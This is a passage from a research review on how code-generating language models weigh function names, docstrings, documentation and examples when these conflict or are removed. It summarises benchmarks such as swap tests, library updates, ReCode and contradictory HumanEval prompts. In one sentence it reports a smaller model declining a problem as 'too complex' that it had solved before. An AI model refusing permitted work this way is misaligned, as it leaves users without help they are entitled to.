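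Inverse scaling makes some sense because a larger model is better at predicting typical code, where `len` almost always means length. The odds model would predict a weaker effect for less standard names, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues found one. When they swapped functions from ordinary repositories and libraries instead of built-ins, the four original GPT-3 models still preferred the wrong body, and larger ones still did worse, but the preference was weaker.

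Models with further training did worse than the models they started from. This was true of the InstructGPT models, which OpenAI trained from GPT-3 to follow instructions, and of the CodeGen models with extra training on Python.

The test could exaggerate the effect because the models may have seen the wrong body in training. That body is the original code from a public repository with at least 100 stars, while probably nobody has ever written the corrected body. A model that had memorised the function would prefer the original too, and the scores can't separate memorisation from the effect being tested. Also, most programmers will never swap `len` and `print`, although popular libraries do sometimes redefine built-in names.

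Chat models didn't report probabilities, so Miceli-Barone and colleagues showed them both complete programs and asked which was more likely to be correct. They presented each pair in both orders, so guessing would give 50%. Two Claude models scored 10 to 18%, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored below 4%. These scores are so far below chance that the models must have systematically chosen the familiar usage.

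In conversation, a model could describe the new meaning of a name and still fail to use it when writing code. ChatGPT correctly explained that the first line swaps `len` and `print`, but insisted through several rounds of hints that its `print(len(x))` was right. GPT-4 made the same mistake at first. When the user asked whether its code was correct, it gave a second wrong version, and after another question it reached `len(print(x))`.

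### Library functions that changed after training

Ordinary library updates create the same conflict as swapping built-ins. A model learns how to call a function, and its knowledge goes out of date when the library's developers change or remove that function. Programmers often respond by pasting the new documentation into the prompt, where it conflicts with what the model learned.

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 such updates from eight Python libraries, including NumPy and SciPy. Of these, 45 removed or deprecated a function, 128 modified one, and 97 added one. Deprecated functions still work, but developers should stop using them. They tested 11 models, none with training data from after December 2023, when the earliest updates appeared. Each model had to write a short example that used the updated function, given a brief description of the change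 either alone or with the full documentation.

They scored the answers in two steps. The adoption rate is the share of answers that at least attempt to use the update, as judged by GPT-5 mini, which agreed with human labels 91.4% of the time. The executable rate is the share of those answers that run. With only the brief description, the adoption rate averaged 74.64% and the executable rate 42.55%. The full documentation raised them to 92.87% and 66.36%. Because the executable rate excludes answers that ignored the update, only about 62% of all answers both used the update and ran, even with the full documentation.

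The results with full documentation depended on the type of change (averages over the 11 models):

| Type of change | Adoption rate | Executable rate |
|---|---|---|
| removed or deprecated, with a replacement | 95% | 77% |
| modified | 87% | 58% |
| newly added | 97% | 64% |

Modified functions are the closest to a conflict between a name and a description. They usually keep their name, while the documentation changes how to call them, often by a single parameter. The models did worst on these. When they failed to adopt a modification, they most often (43.4% of cases) called the right function but ignored the new parameters. Removed functions are easier because the prompt names a replacement, which the models often already knew. New functions have no old meaning to override, so most failures on them don't involve a conflict.

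However, a similar name can be enough to make a model call the wrong function. NumPy 2.0 added `unique_values`. When Ashik and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the new function's documentation and asked for an example, the model called the older function `unique` and used the new name only for the variable that stored the result.

More documentation didn't help every model. On modified functions, the executable rate fell from 41.90% to 14.29% for CodeLlama-13B and from 77.69% to 70.16% for GPT-4o mini when they received the full documentation. Larger models usually adopted updates more often, but their code wasn't consistently more likely to run.

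Asking the models to reason first and then check their own answer against the documentation raised the average executable rate from about 66% to 74%. Most of the improvement came from the checking. For a removed function, the checks included whether the old function still appeared in the code, so the models were in effect asked to look for the conflict.

These figures are better evidence of whether models use documentation than of why it fails. Of 781 answers that adopted an update and then crashed under the best prompt, 47.9% crashed for reasons unrelated to the update, such as syntax errors. Another 26.6% had wrong parameters, which might come from outdated memory or ordinary mistakes. Clear reversions to the old function were rarer. Among the 195 answers that didn't adopt the update at all, 16.4% used only the old function, 12.3% mixed old and new, and 42.1% left out what the update required.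 The models are also old by 2026 standards.

### Stating a change or leaving it implied

In *Quantification du conflit entre mémoire paramétrique et mémoire contextuelle*, De Bosschere, Lyonnais and colleagues tested newer models, the Qwen3.5 family from 2026. They invented a new version of NumPy in which every function had a new name but the same behaviour. In one test they added a suffix, so `np.mean` became `np.mean_v2`. In the other they capitalised the first letter, making it `np.Mean`. They told the model in the prompt that it must follow the new documentation or the code wouldn't run.

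One version of the documentation stated the renaming rule in words, for example that every function now ends in `_v2`. A second listed the functions with their new names and arguments, without stating the rule. A third listed only the new names and gave similar results to the second. The models then tried to solve 159 NumPy problems. De Bosschere and colleagues ran the code with both ordinary NumPy and a version that accepts only the new names, to tell whether a model had followed the documentation, reverted to the old names, or written code that worked with neither version.

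| Qwen3.5 model | Ordinary NumPy | `_v2`, rule stated | `_v2`, rule implied | Capital, rule stated | Capital, rule implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 36% | 37% | 6% |
| 9 billion | 74% | 55% | 46% | 47% | 14% |
| 35 billion | 81% | 73% | 70% | 68% | 36% |

The documentation had much more effect when it stated the rule. The difference was largest for the capital letter, where the 35-billion-parameter model solved 68% of the problems with the rule stated and 36% without. The suffix was easier to follow, perhaps because the model only has to add the same few characters each time, or because `mean_v2` looks like a name a developer might choose.

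The results on ordinary NumPy show that when the capital letter was only implied, the largest model solved another 23% of the problems with the old names, so it was reverting to memory. When the documentation stated the rule, that figure was 0%. The model's success rate was still about 12 points lower than on the original problems. Some answers followed the new convention inconsistently and others had faulty logic. One smaller model declined to solve a problem, calling it too complex, although it had solved the same problem with ordinary NumPy.

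These success rates are pass@10, so a user who asks only once would see more failures. The conditions cover different numbers of problems because computing time ran out. For the largest model, the implied-suffix result comes from 53 problems and the implied-capital result from 90, so small differences between conditions are weak evidence.

In this study larger models handled the change better, while in the swap test they often did worse. The two results are compatible. Miceli-Barone and colleagues mostly measured which text a model assigned a higher probability, without giving it instructions, and most of their models had little or no training in following instructions. The Qwen3.5 models had that training, and their prompt explicitly stated that the documentation had changed. Size probably strengthens both a model's memory of the usual meaning and its ability to use a correction, so the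 stronger effect would depend on how clearly the prompt states the correction.

If the same holds for docstrings, a docstring that mentions the conflict ("Despite its name, this function returns the sum") should work better than one that just describes a sum, though none of these studies tested this. De Bosschere and colleagues also renamed functions without changing their behaviour, which is the reverse of a misleading name. Their results concern whether a prompt can override memory, not which one a model follows when a function's name and description conflict.

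### Evidence on current models

Nobody appears to have repeated Jones and Steinhardt's test on models from 2025 or 2026, so the direct evidence on names against docstrings is about four years old. Repeating it exactly would be difficult, because OpenAI had withdrawn the Codex models from its public service by 2023, as Miceli-Barone and colleagues note. Recent studies of misleading names leave out one side of the conflict. Abdelsalam and colleagues set names and comments against finished code. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) has models complete code with misleading names, but without the HumanEval description.

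The nearest modern equivalent tests documentation against example tests. In *When Specifications Conflict*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took problems from MBPP and wrote a slightly different version of each, giving 67 pairs of incompatible behaviours. Each prompt contained documentation for one behaviour and visible tests for the other. Models followed the tests in anywhere from 16.5% of cases (Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model) to 97.1% (Claude Opus 4.8), with GPT-4.1-nano at 17.4% and Kimi K3 at 94.0%. Weaker models generally followed the documentation and the strongest ones followed the tests, although the trend wasn't perfectly smooth.

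Wang and colleagues set documentation against tests and kept each function's original signature, so their results don't show how the same models would treat a function's name. The results do suggest that extending the Codex result, which comes from a single 2022 model, to current models is risky, because even models from roughly the same period can differ by 80 percentage points on one kind of conflict.

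Their method would also fix the main flaw in Jones and Steinhardt's design. For every pair of behaviours, they swap which one the documentation describes and which one the tests check, as well as the order in which the two appear. In the running example, one prompt would pair the name `product_plus_2` with a docstring about a sum, and another would pair the name `sum_inputs` with a docstring about the product plus two. A model that tends to write sums regardless of the cues would match the docstring in the first case and the name in the second, so the average would correctly show no preference for either cue. With only the first prompt, the model would appear to favour docstrings.

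The order of the specifications mattered mainly when models had no strong preference between them. Wang and colleagues compared formulas, plain descriptions and examples in a larger set of 550 mathematical conflicts. In most comparisons, models chose whichever specification came second only 51 to 55% of the time. But when they chose between a formula on its own and a formula embedded in a sentence, which they otherwise treated as about equally good, they chose whichever came second 67.86% of the time. If that carries over to code, the position of a name should matter most when the name and the docstring are about equally convincing.

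In these mathematical conflicts, Wang and colleagues also let two models answer that they were uncertain. DeepSeek-V4 did so in about 6% of cases and GPT-5-nano in about 17%. In the rest, the models nearly always followed one of the prompt's two specifications, even though the two couldn't both be right.

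## Experiments that remove or blur the name or the docstring

A simpler way to study names and docstrings is to remove one and count how many more problems the model gets wrong. These tests need no contradictory prompts, so a researcher can run them on a standard benchmark such as HumanEval. They measure how much the name or docstring adds when it agrees with the rest of the prompt, not which one the model follows when the two disagree.

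As with Shapley values, these experiments can fail to show which source a model would follow in a conflict, because the name and the docstring can stand in for each other when they agree. A model that can write the right program from the docstring alone can still write it when a researcher renames the function `foo`, even if it would follow the name in a conflict.

In Jones and Steinhardt's experiment, Codex didn't need function names to answer the requests, so removing them would have made names seem unimportant. Yet contradictory names nearly always stopped Codex from following the description. It's just as easy to overestimate the docstring's influence by removing it. If a model fails without the docstring, the name probably didn't contain enough information to write the function, but the model might still follow that name over a docstring that contradicts it.

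### Deleting the docstring or calling every function `foo`

Yetiştiren, Özsoy and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Code Quality of AI-Assisted Code Generation Tools*, ran both removals on all 164 HumanEval problems. They tested ChatGPT and two coding assistants, GitHub Copilot (then based on Codex) and Amazon CodeWhisperer, and counted a program as correct if it passed every test:

| Tool | Original prompt | Function renamed `foo` | Docstring deleted |
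|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 65.2% | 61.6% | 22.0% |
| GitHub Copilot | 46.3% | 42.1% | 20.1% |
| Amazon CodeWhisperer | 31.1% | 27.4% | 14.6% |

With the functions renamed, each tool solved a net six or seven fewer problems. With the docstrings deleted, CodeWhisperer solved 27 fewer, Copilot 43 fewer and ChatGPT 71 fewer. ChatGPT's lead over Copilot shrank from 19 percentage points to 2. This suggests that without docstrings, the prompt limited the results more than the tools' ability did, since nobody could work out some of these functions from their signatures alone.

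For example, `will_it_fly(q, w)` should return true if the list `q` reads the same in both directions and its sum is at most `w`. CodeWhisperer solved this with the docstring. Without it, CodeWhisperer wrote a function that returns "NO" if `q` is 0, "YES" if `q` is 1, and otherwise subtracts `w` from `q` and repeats the checks. ChatGPT wrote no code. The tools did better when the names were self-explanatory, as they often were for tasks such as searching for a substring.

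The comparison exaggerates how much the descriptions matter, because HumanEval's docstrings also contain the examples. Deleting a docstring removes both the description and the examples, while renaming the function to `foo` removes only its name.

Renaming a function sometimes broke a correct answer even though the docstring still specified the whole task. ChatGPT passed every test for `separate_paren_groups` and none after the function was renamed `foo`. CodeWhisperer solved `decimal_to_binary`, which must also add "db" to both ends of the result, but under the name `foo` it wrote an unrelated line that used an undefined variable. Copilot and ChatGPT solved this problem under either name. With one program per problem, some of these changes could be due to chance.

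### Names built from the request

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation*, found even less benefit from meaningful names. Their benchmark, ODEX, contains 945 requests from the programming forum Stack Overflow in four languages. The original answers were often single lines of code, so the researchers had to wrap them in functions and invent names. By default they used the number of the forum post, as in `f_3844801`. They also tried giving every function the same name, and building a name from the first few words of the request, such as `decode_a_hex_string`. These are the pass@1 scores of a large Codex model:

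| Language of the request | Post number | Same name for all | Name from the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 47.2% | 43.1% | 43.2% |
| Spanish | 47.4% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Japanese | 41.5% | 38.3% | 38.0% |
| Russian | 51.9% | 48.1% | 48.3% |

Wang and colleagues write that meaningful names barely improved on the default, but in their results these names did worse in every language. Compared with giving every function the same name, meaningful names made almost no difference except in Spanish, where they did slightly worse. Wang and colleagues explain that a name made from the request adds no new meaning and may lose some. By contrast, adding one example test to the docstring raised the English score from 47.2% to 63.4%.

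Their explanation doesn't cover the three-to-seven-point gap between the first two columns, since neither `f_3844801` nor a constant name describes the task. Something other than meaning must be responsible, perhaps how familiar the format is to the model. This makes the `foo` results harder to interpret, because those losses were only about four points.

### Typos, synonyms and stray capitals

The ReCode benchmark, by a different group of Wang and colleagues at Amazon, blurs names and docstrings without removing them. It makes ten kinds of change to docstrings and six to names. For example, the name `find_char_long` can become:

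- `findCharLong` (a different naming style)
- `finf_char_long` (a typing error)
- `find_cahr_long` (two letters swapped)
- `finD_chaR_long` (random capitals)
- `found_chars_long` (different word forms)
- `discover_char_long` (a synonym)

The docstring changes include most of these, as well as translating the text into German and back. Five people rated samples of the altered prompts, and for 90% of the samples, a majority judged that the meaning was exactly the same.

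ReCode scores models by their worst case. For each random kind of change it makes five altered versions of a prompt, and the model gets credit for a problem only if it solves all five. The share of problems that pass this test is the *robust pass@1*. The *robust drop* is the loss relative to the ordinary score:

$$\text{robust drop}=\frac{\text{pass@1}-\text{robust pass@1}}{\text{pass@1}}$$

If a model normally solves 50 problems but only 30 of them in all five versions, its robust drop is 40%. For pass@k, the researchers use the usual formula but count an answer as correct only if the corresponding answers to all the altered versions are also correct.

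On HumanEval, the average robust drop across nine models was 61% for docstring changes and 42% for name changes. On MBPP, the drops were 75% and 47%. These figures aren't a fair comparison, because the model's answers have to stay correct under every kind of change in the group, which can mean up to 50 altered docstrings but only 30 altered names. Suppose each altered version independently had a 2% chance of breaking a correct answer. About 36% of answers would stay correct across 50 versions (0.98^50) and 55% across 30 (0.98^30). The drops would then be 64% and 45%, close to the HumanEval results, even though the two kinds of change were equally harmful.

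A fairer test compares the same kind of change in both places. Averaging the nine models' separate results gives these robust drops:

| Change | HumanEval: docstring | HumanEval: name | MBPP: docstring | MBPP: name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| typing errors | 36% | 15% | 48% | 6% |
| swapped letters | 32% | 10% | 39% | 7% |
| random capitals | 45% | 16% | 50% | 10% |
| different word forms | 10% | 2% | 11% | 3% |
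| synonyms | 39% | 17% | 58% | 8% |

Docstring changes still did more damage in every row, so the pooling explains only part of the gap. Length probably explains more of it, since a docstring has many words to damage and a name has only a few. Synonyms can also ruin a technical term, as when ReCode replaced "string" with "chain". On the other hand, the models tolerated changes to names better even though the altered names scored lower than the altered docstrings on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning to the originals (0.81 against 0.93 on average, where 1 is identical).

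Changing only the naming style had little effect on average, but it could turn a correct answer into a wrong one. When the function was called `remove_lowercase`, the 16-billion-parameter CodeGen model wrote code that correctly removed the lowercase letters from a string. When the name was `removeLowercase`, its code converted the whole string to lowercase, even though the docstring was the same and the examples showed what to return.

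These models were weak by current standards, and small differences in their results are mostly noise. The best model solved 30.5% of the original HumanEval problems. The worst solved 10.4%, or 17 problems, so losing a single problem gave it a robust drop of 6%. Some changes appeared to help. The smallest Python-trained CodeGen model solved 38 of the original problems and 41 after ReCode put the docstrings into the past tense.

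### Removing only what the rest of the prompt repeats

Deleting a whole docstring can make a problem impossible, in which case the model's failure is uninformative. In *A Simple, Yet Effective Approach to Finding Biases in Code Generation*, Mouselinos, Malinowski and Michalewski (2023) tried to remove only information that a reader could recover from the rest of the prompt. They divided each HumanEval and MBPP prompt into a name, a description and examples, and changed these parts one or two at a time.

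They replaced the function's name with `func`, including in the examples, so that the examples wouldn't reveal the original name. Other placeholders, such as `XYZ`, gave the same results, so the unexplained gap between meaningless names in ODEX may not be a general problem. To change the description, they found keywords with a small language model and deleted a keyword only if a similar word remained or if the signature or examples showed the same thing. For instance, they could delete "list" if the examples contained lists. The third kind of change was to delete all the examples.

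On average, `func` reduced scores by 19%, deleting all the eligible keywords by 22%, and deleting the examples by 15%. These are relative losses over several models, and the models varied a lot. The table shows pass@1 on HumanEval for three of the larger ones (Bloom is an open model trained on many human languages):

| Prompt | Codex (newer version) | CodeGen, 6 billion | Bloom, 176 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
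| original | 49.4% | 26.1% | 16.4% |
| name replaced with `func` | 44.5% | 18.2% | 14.0% |
| keywords deleted | 37.1% | 13.9% | 11.5% |
| examples deleted | 41.4% | 20.4% | 15.2% |
| `func` and keywords deleted | 24.2% | 11.5% | 10.3% |
| `func` and examples deleted | 34.1% | 16.0% | 14.0% |

Renaming functions to `func` lowered Codex's score by 4.9 points, close to the 4.2 points that Copilot lost in the `foo` test. Since Copilot ran on a Codex model, the two studies roughly confirm each other. CodeGen started from a much lower score and lost 7.9 points, or 30% of its correct answers.

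Mouselinos and colleagues attribute the losses from `func` to memorisation, meaning that the model recognises a name from its training data and copies code that went with it. That may be true of some answers, but a model that read the name and used its meaning would lose accuracy too. One of their examples fits this second explanation better. InCoder, an open model for code, correctly solved `pairs_sum_to_zero`, which checks whether two numbers in a list add up to zero. Without the name and the examples, it tried to add up each number on its own. The prompt still asked for "two distinct elements" but no longer contained the word "pairs".

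They also tested whether training could make models less dependent on these cues. Fine-tuning on MBPP problems with some of the cues removed raised a small Bloom model's pass@1 on `func` prompts from 2.5% to 3.0%, and adding contest problems with long descriptions raised it to 3.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning on MBPP had no effect. The absolute gains are tiny, but they suggest that a model's dependence on names comes partly from its training data and can change.

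### Renaming the functions a model calls

Names also matter when a model only has to call a function. In *Evaluating In-Context Learning of Libraries for Code Generation*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2023) gave models a library of 20 functions for working with images and asked them to write programs that used it. The prompt explained the library with 20 example programs, descriptions of the functions, or the functions' code. The researchers then replaced the functions' names with synonyms or random strings.

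The condition with descriptions is the closest to a docstring test. These are the scores for a task that involves finding and labelling objects in a picture, where 100 is perfect:

| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.8 | 60.3 | 58.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.2 | 26.3 | 24.0 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | 24.1 | 21.3 | 16.5 |

With random function names, GPT-4 lost 8% of its score, Llama-2 lost 32%, and GPT-3.5 lost 43%. The descriptions still explained what each function did, so GPT-4 was evidently better at using them without help from the names.

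The two weaker models seem to have had different problems. Llama-2 did nearly as well with synonyms as with the original names, so it apparently relied on what the names meant. GPT-3.5 did almost as badly with synonyms as with random strings, even though the synonyms kept most of the meaning. Patel and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 already knew this library from its training. If so, it did worse partly because the synonyms replaced names it recognised.

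Example programs didn't consistently make up for the missing names. On the labelling task, GPT-3.5 lost 14% with random names when it had examples, compared with 43% when it had descriptions. But when it answered questions about pictures, random names hurt more with examples, cutting its score from 51.4 to 32.4, than with descriptions, where the score fell from 36.8 to 31.7.

### Docstrings in real projects

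Most of these tests use short, self-contained functions, but Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (*Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, 2025) tested seven models on 400 Python classes from real GitHub projects. A class is a group of related functions, called methods, that share data. The researchers gave the models the signatures, varied how much of the original docstrings they included, and had the models write the bodies.

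The models got 84 to 89% right on an artificial benchmark of classes but only 25 to 34% on real ones. Complete docstrings improved the real-world results by 1 to 3% in some cases, but the effect wasn't statistically significant. The models did about equally badly on classes from before and after their training data ended, so memorised code is unlikely to explain why docstrings made so little difference.

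One class in the dataset suggests a better explanation. The docstring of its method `get_domain_for_request` describes it as returning the domain used to identify the subdomain part for the request, which adds little to the name. The body is `return get_domain()`, which calls a helper function from elsewhere in the project that neither the name nor the docstring mentions.

The errors also suggest that the models lacked knowledge of the project. In the real classes, the most common failures came from using attributes that an object didn't have or values of the wrong type. In the artificial benchmark, the code more often ran but gave the wrong result. A docstring that explains a method's purpose can help with wrong results, but it usually doesn't list the attributes of other objects in the project.

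Rahman and colleagues also added similar code from other projects to the prompt. This improved correctness by 4 to 7% when the docstrings were incomplete, but did little when they were complete. The added code apparently supplied some of the information missing from the incomplete docstrings.

### Why the losses differ so much

These studies probably disagree mainly because the rest of the prompt repeats the missing cue to different degrees. In HumanEval, the docstring usually covers everything the name expresses and adds rules and examples, so deleting it hurts performance far more than renaming the function does. In ODEX, the meaningful names are pieces of the request and add nothing to it. In the real classes, the docstrings often reword the signatures, much as Haldar and Hockenmaier found in public Python code, so deleting them also has little effect on performance.

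How well a description makes up for a lost name also depends on how well the model can use the description. GPT-4 and Llama-2 had the same descriptions of the same library, but when the names became random, Llama-2 lost four times as large a share of its score as GPT-4 did.

The paired removals by Mouselinos and colleagues allow a rough check of this explanation. If two cues can substitute for each other, removing both should lower the score by more than the sum of the two separate drops, because each separate removal leaves the other cue in place. Renaming the function to `func` lowered Codex's score by 4.9 points, and removing the keywords lowered it by 12.3. Doing both lowered it by 25.2 points, more than the sum of 17.2, so the name and the keywords had been substituting for each other.

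CodeGen doesn't fit this pattern. Its separate losses add up to 20.1 points, but its loss with both cues removed was only 14.6. Bloom's separate losses also add up to slightly more than its combined loss (7.3 points against 6.1). A likely reason is that these weaker models often needed both cues to solve a problem, so the same failure was counted in both separate losses but only once in the combined loss.

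## What a wrong or contradictory description does to generated code

A model given a faulty description has to infer the task from the function's name, the examples or similar problems in its training data, unless it detects the fault and responds with a clarifying question. If only the name is misleading, the model can still rely on the description. Researchers have deliberately damaged descriptions and measured how often the generated code still worked. The results range from almost no effect to almost total failure, and much of that variation comes from how much correct information remained in the prompt.

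### A task that contradicts itself

*When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to rewrite the tasks in HumanEval and MBPP in three ways. The incomplete version omits a necessary detail, the ambiguous version has more than one reading, and the contradictory version contains conflicting requirements. Five researchers reviewed all the rewrites. They rated 85% as natural and 93% as having the intended fault, and the team corrected the rest by hand.

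One HumanEval problem, slightly paraphrased, looks like this:

```python
def concatenate(strings: List[str]) -> str:
    """Join the strings in the list into one string."""
```

The original also has an example in which `['a', 'b', 'c']` gives `'abc'`. The contradictory version has no examples and changes the return type:

```python
def concatenate(strings: List[str]) -> int:
    """Join the strings in the list into one string, but give back
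    an integer. Lists of integers should work too."""
```

Larbi and colleagues scored every answer with the benchmark's original tests, which still expect a string. Here are three answers a model might give:

| What the model writes | Result for `['a', 'b', 'c']` | Original tests |
|---|---|---|
| `return "".join(strings)` | `'abc'` | pass |
| `return int("".join(strings))` | crashes | fail |
| `return len("".join(strings))` | 3 | fail |

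A model that follows the rewritten prompt's request for an integer scores zero, so pass@1 on this prompt measures how often a model guesses the original task.

Other rewrites have the same problem. One describes the task as finding the first duplicate in an array and then as finding the last one. Another adds a second parameter, `ignore_case`, to a function that the original examples call with a single argument. If a model copies the new signature, its code will crash on those calls, even if the rest of it is correct.

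### How far accuracy fell

The researchers tested GPT-4 and a small and a large version each of CodeLlama, DeepSeek Coder and Qwen2.5, with one greedy answer per task. These are averages over the seven models, calculated from their separate results:

| Benchmark | Description | Passes | Runs but fails a test | Doesn't run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | original | 68% | 25% | 7% |
| HumanEval | incomplete | 45% | 45% | 10% |
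| HumanEval | ambiguous | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| HumanEval | contradictory | 7% | 71% | 22% |
| MBPP | original | 42% | 36% | 22% |
| MBPP | incomplete | 24% | 42% | 34% |
| MBPP | ambiguous | 26% | 40% | 34% |
| MBPP | contradictory | 17% | 54% | 29% |

Larbi and colleagues summarise the damage as a loss of 20 to 40 points, but contradictory HumanEval prompts caused losses of 33.5 to 77.5 points. The smallest loss was for a CodeLlama model that started at only 37.8, and the largest was for the larger Qwen model. Larger models did little better than small ones on these prompts. The large models and GPT-4 solved between 4.9% and 9.1% of the tasks, and the small ones between 4.3% and 8.5%.

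Most of the extra failures on HumanEval were programs that ran but returned the wrong result. With contradictory prompts, 95% of GPT-4's programs ran but only 6.7% passed the tests, so checking only that the code ran would have missed most of the failures.

The contradictions did less harm on MBPP, possibly because its original descriptions have no signature that a rewrite could damage. On HumanEval, the rewrites sometimes removed the signature. For example, `flip_case` swaps capital and lower-case letters, but its ambiguous version describes letters that "stand tall" and letters that "crouch", and omits the function's name and the example. Because the name and example are also missing, a model's failure on this prompt is weak evidence about the effect of ambiguous wording alone.

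The models were also poor at spotting the faults. Larbi and colleagues mixed 300 original descriptions with 300 rewritten ones and asked each model which were clear. They scored the answers with a correlation coefficient that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. The best models reached 0.47 on HumanEval and 0.45 on MBPP, and the worst were slightly below zero. Most models found contradictions easier to classify than ambiguity or missing details, but the models' explanations of what was wrong were nearly always unclear or irrelevant. The models knew they were looking for faults in this separate test, so one that can find a contradiction when asked may still write code without mentioning it.

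### Milder faults

A contradiction harms generated code far less when the description itself stays correct. Wu and Fard made HumanEval prompts inconsistent mainly by changing the examples. In `incr_list`, the text describes adding 1 to each element, but the changed examples add 2. ChatGPT's pass@1 fell from 65.6% to 53.3% on the inconsistent prompts, to 33.8% on ambiguous ones, and to 28.0% on incomplete ones. Contradiction was therefore the mildest of the three faults, whereas Larbi and colleagues found it to be the worst. Wu and Fard's tests agree with the text, so a model that follows the text and ignores the examples passes.

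These results suggest that ChatGPT usually followed the description over the examples, since it kept about four-fifths of its original score. Wu and Fard didn't count how many of the failures added 2, so we don't know how often ChatGPT followed the examples. It responded with a question to only 5.8% of the inconsistent prompts, compared with 31.7% of the incomplete ones, so missing information was apparently easier for it to detect than conflicting information.

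Ambiguity also lowers scores less when the descriptions are rewritten carefully. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) required that the original behaviour remain a plausible reading of every ambiguous description, and people checked this for all the HumanEval variants. GPT-4 lost between 4 and 13 points on these variants, depending on the kind of ambiguity. It lost 39 points on Larbi and colleagues' ambiguous prompts, starting from almost the same score.

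In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a function is described as returning the strings that contain a given "pattern", which could mean literal text or a regular expression (a formula that matches many strings). A model can resolve this ambiguity by using the function's name, `filter_by_substring`, because a substring is literal text.

Each model also answered every prompt five times, and its answers were compared in pairs. For GPT-4 on HumanEval, the share of pairs with different test results rose from 14% with clear descriptions to 28% with ambiguous ones, so the model often interpreted the same prompt in different ways. When models were asked whether a description was ambiguous, only about half of their yes answers were correct. A model that called every description ambiguous, as Claude 3.5 nearly did, would have done as well, because the test included a clear counterpart for each ambiguous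 description.

### Does repeated information protect a model?

HumanEval descriptions average only 231 characters, so losing a single phrase can matter a great deal. Contest problems usually repeat the same information in the story, the list of constraints, the input format and the worked samples. Akli and colleagues compared the two kinds of prompt to see whether this repetition makes up for missing or weakened requirements.

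They used all of HumanEval and 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, with ten models from CodeLlama-7B to GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 mini made up to three damaged versions of each prompt. One lacked a requirement, one used vaguer words and names, and one had typing and formatting errors. The average changes in pass@1 were:

| Damage | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| one requirement removed | −11.8 points | −0.9 points |
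| vaguer words and names | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| typing and formatting errors | −1.5 | −0.4 |

In Akli and colleagues' tests, models lost correct answers nearly as often on LiveCodeBench's longer prompts as on HumanEval's. When a requirement was missing, they failed 24 of the roughly 120 HumanEval problems they had solved on average (20%), and 39 of about 258 on LiveCodeBench (15%). With vaguer wording, the shares were 16% and 17%. These counts support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that rich, repetitive prompts are robust.

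The net scores differ so much because many wrong LiveCodeBench answers became right. When the description was missing a requirement, an average of 29 problems per model went from fail to pass on LiveCodeBench, compared with 5 on HumanEval. The models started with about 800 failures each on LiveCodeBench and 44 on HumanEval, so far more LiveCodeBench answers could become correct by chance.

Akli and colleagues think many of these improvements weren't luck. In one problem, a traveller must visit every city in a road network while covering the shortest total distance. The right answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the longest route between two cities. Given the full prompt, a model subtracted only the longest single road and got 14 instead of 11. After the researchers deleted the upper limit on road lengths, it used the right formula. They suggest that the limit had triggered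 a memorised shortcut.

That explanation is plausible for one problem, but the overall pattern looks a lot like chance. The paper's evidence for a real effect is that vaguer wording led at least two models to improve on the same 69 problems. But there were 411 improvements across all models, and spreading them randomly over the 1,055 problems would give about 62 problems with two or more. When requirements were missing, 27 problems had two or more improvements, compared with about 34 expected by chance. Under vaguer wording, three or more models improved on the same problem more often than chance would predict (15 problems against about 8), though this could just mean that some problems were within reach of several models.

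In the same experiment, Akli and colleagues first reworded only the docstring of the vaguer HumanEval prompts, then changed the function's name as well, for example from `intersperse` to `place_between`. Across the ten models, rewording the docstring lowered scores by 3.9 points, and changing the names lowered them by another 3.2. Claude Sonnet 4's score didn't drop with the new docstring but fell 7.3 points with the new names, so even a fairly strong model was relying on names to some extent.

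### Outvoting a wrong statement

These prompts omitted information but contained no false statements, which are harder to overcome than omissions. `intersperse` puts a number between neighbouring elements of a list. Akli and colleagues deleted the words that specify where the number goes, but the example still gave `[1, 4, 2, 4, 3]` as the output for `[1, 2, 3]` and 4. In the odds model, a deleted phrase stops contributing, whereas a wrong phrase, such as "add the number at the end", would lower the odds of the right program.

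With invented numbers, say the example favours the right program 1,000 to 1 and the name favours it 10 to 1. If the two are independent, together they favour it 10,000 to 1. A wrong phrase that favours the other program 100 to 1 reduces those odds to 100 to 1, and the model still gets the task right. If the example is missing too, the odds become 10 to 100, which favours the wrong program. Repetition helps only if the copies are independent and the error hasn't spread to them, as it does when a programmer copies a wrong description into the examples.

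Wu and Fard also tested prompts with both kinds of damage. In `incr_list`, the description no longer specifies the number to add and the examples add 2, so nothing in the prompt indicates the intended 1. ChatGPT's pass@1 on such prompts was 20.4%. Unlike Codex's loss in the paired removals, this loss (45.4 points) is barely larger than the two separate losses combined (44.1), so there is little sign that the text and the examples had been compensating for damage to each other. The comparison is rough, because many of the ambiguous descriptions also contain wrong requirements.

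### Wrong comments at the start of an answer

A wrong description can also appear in the model's own answer, since models often write comments before the code, and those comments become part of the input for the code that follows. In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how much the content of these comments matters. They had three stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7, solve LiveCodeBench problems and begin each solution with 5 to 15 lines of comments explaining the method. They then placed only these comments at the start of a weaker model's answer and had it continue as if it had written them.

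Comments from correct solutions raised pass@1 by an average of 17.2 points across four weaker models and three sources. In one problem, someone may have held down one key too long while typing a word, and the task is to count the words they could have meant. For "aabbb" there are 4 (the word itself, "abbb", "aabb" and "aab"). Without the comment, Qwen3-8B multiplied the lengths of the groups of identical letters, which gives 2 × 3 = 6. With a comment explaining that the extra letters in each group have to be added, as in 1 + (2 − 1) + (3 − 1) = 4, the model wrote the correct sum.

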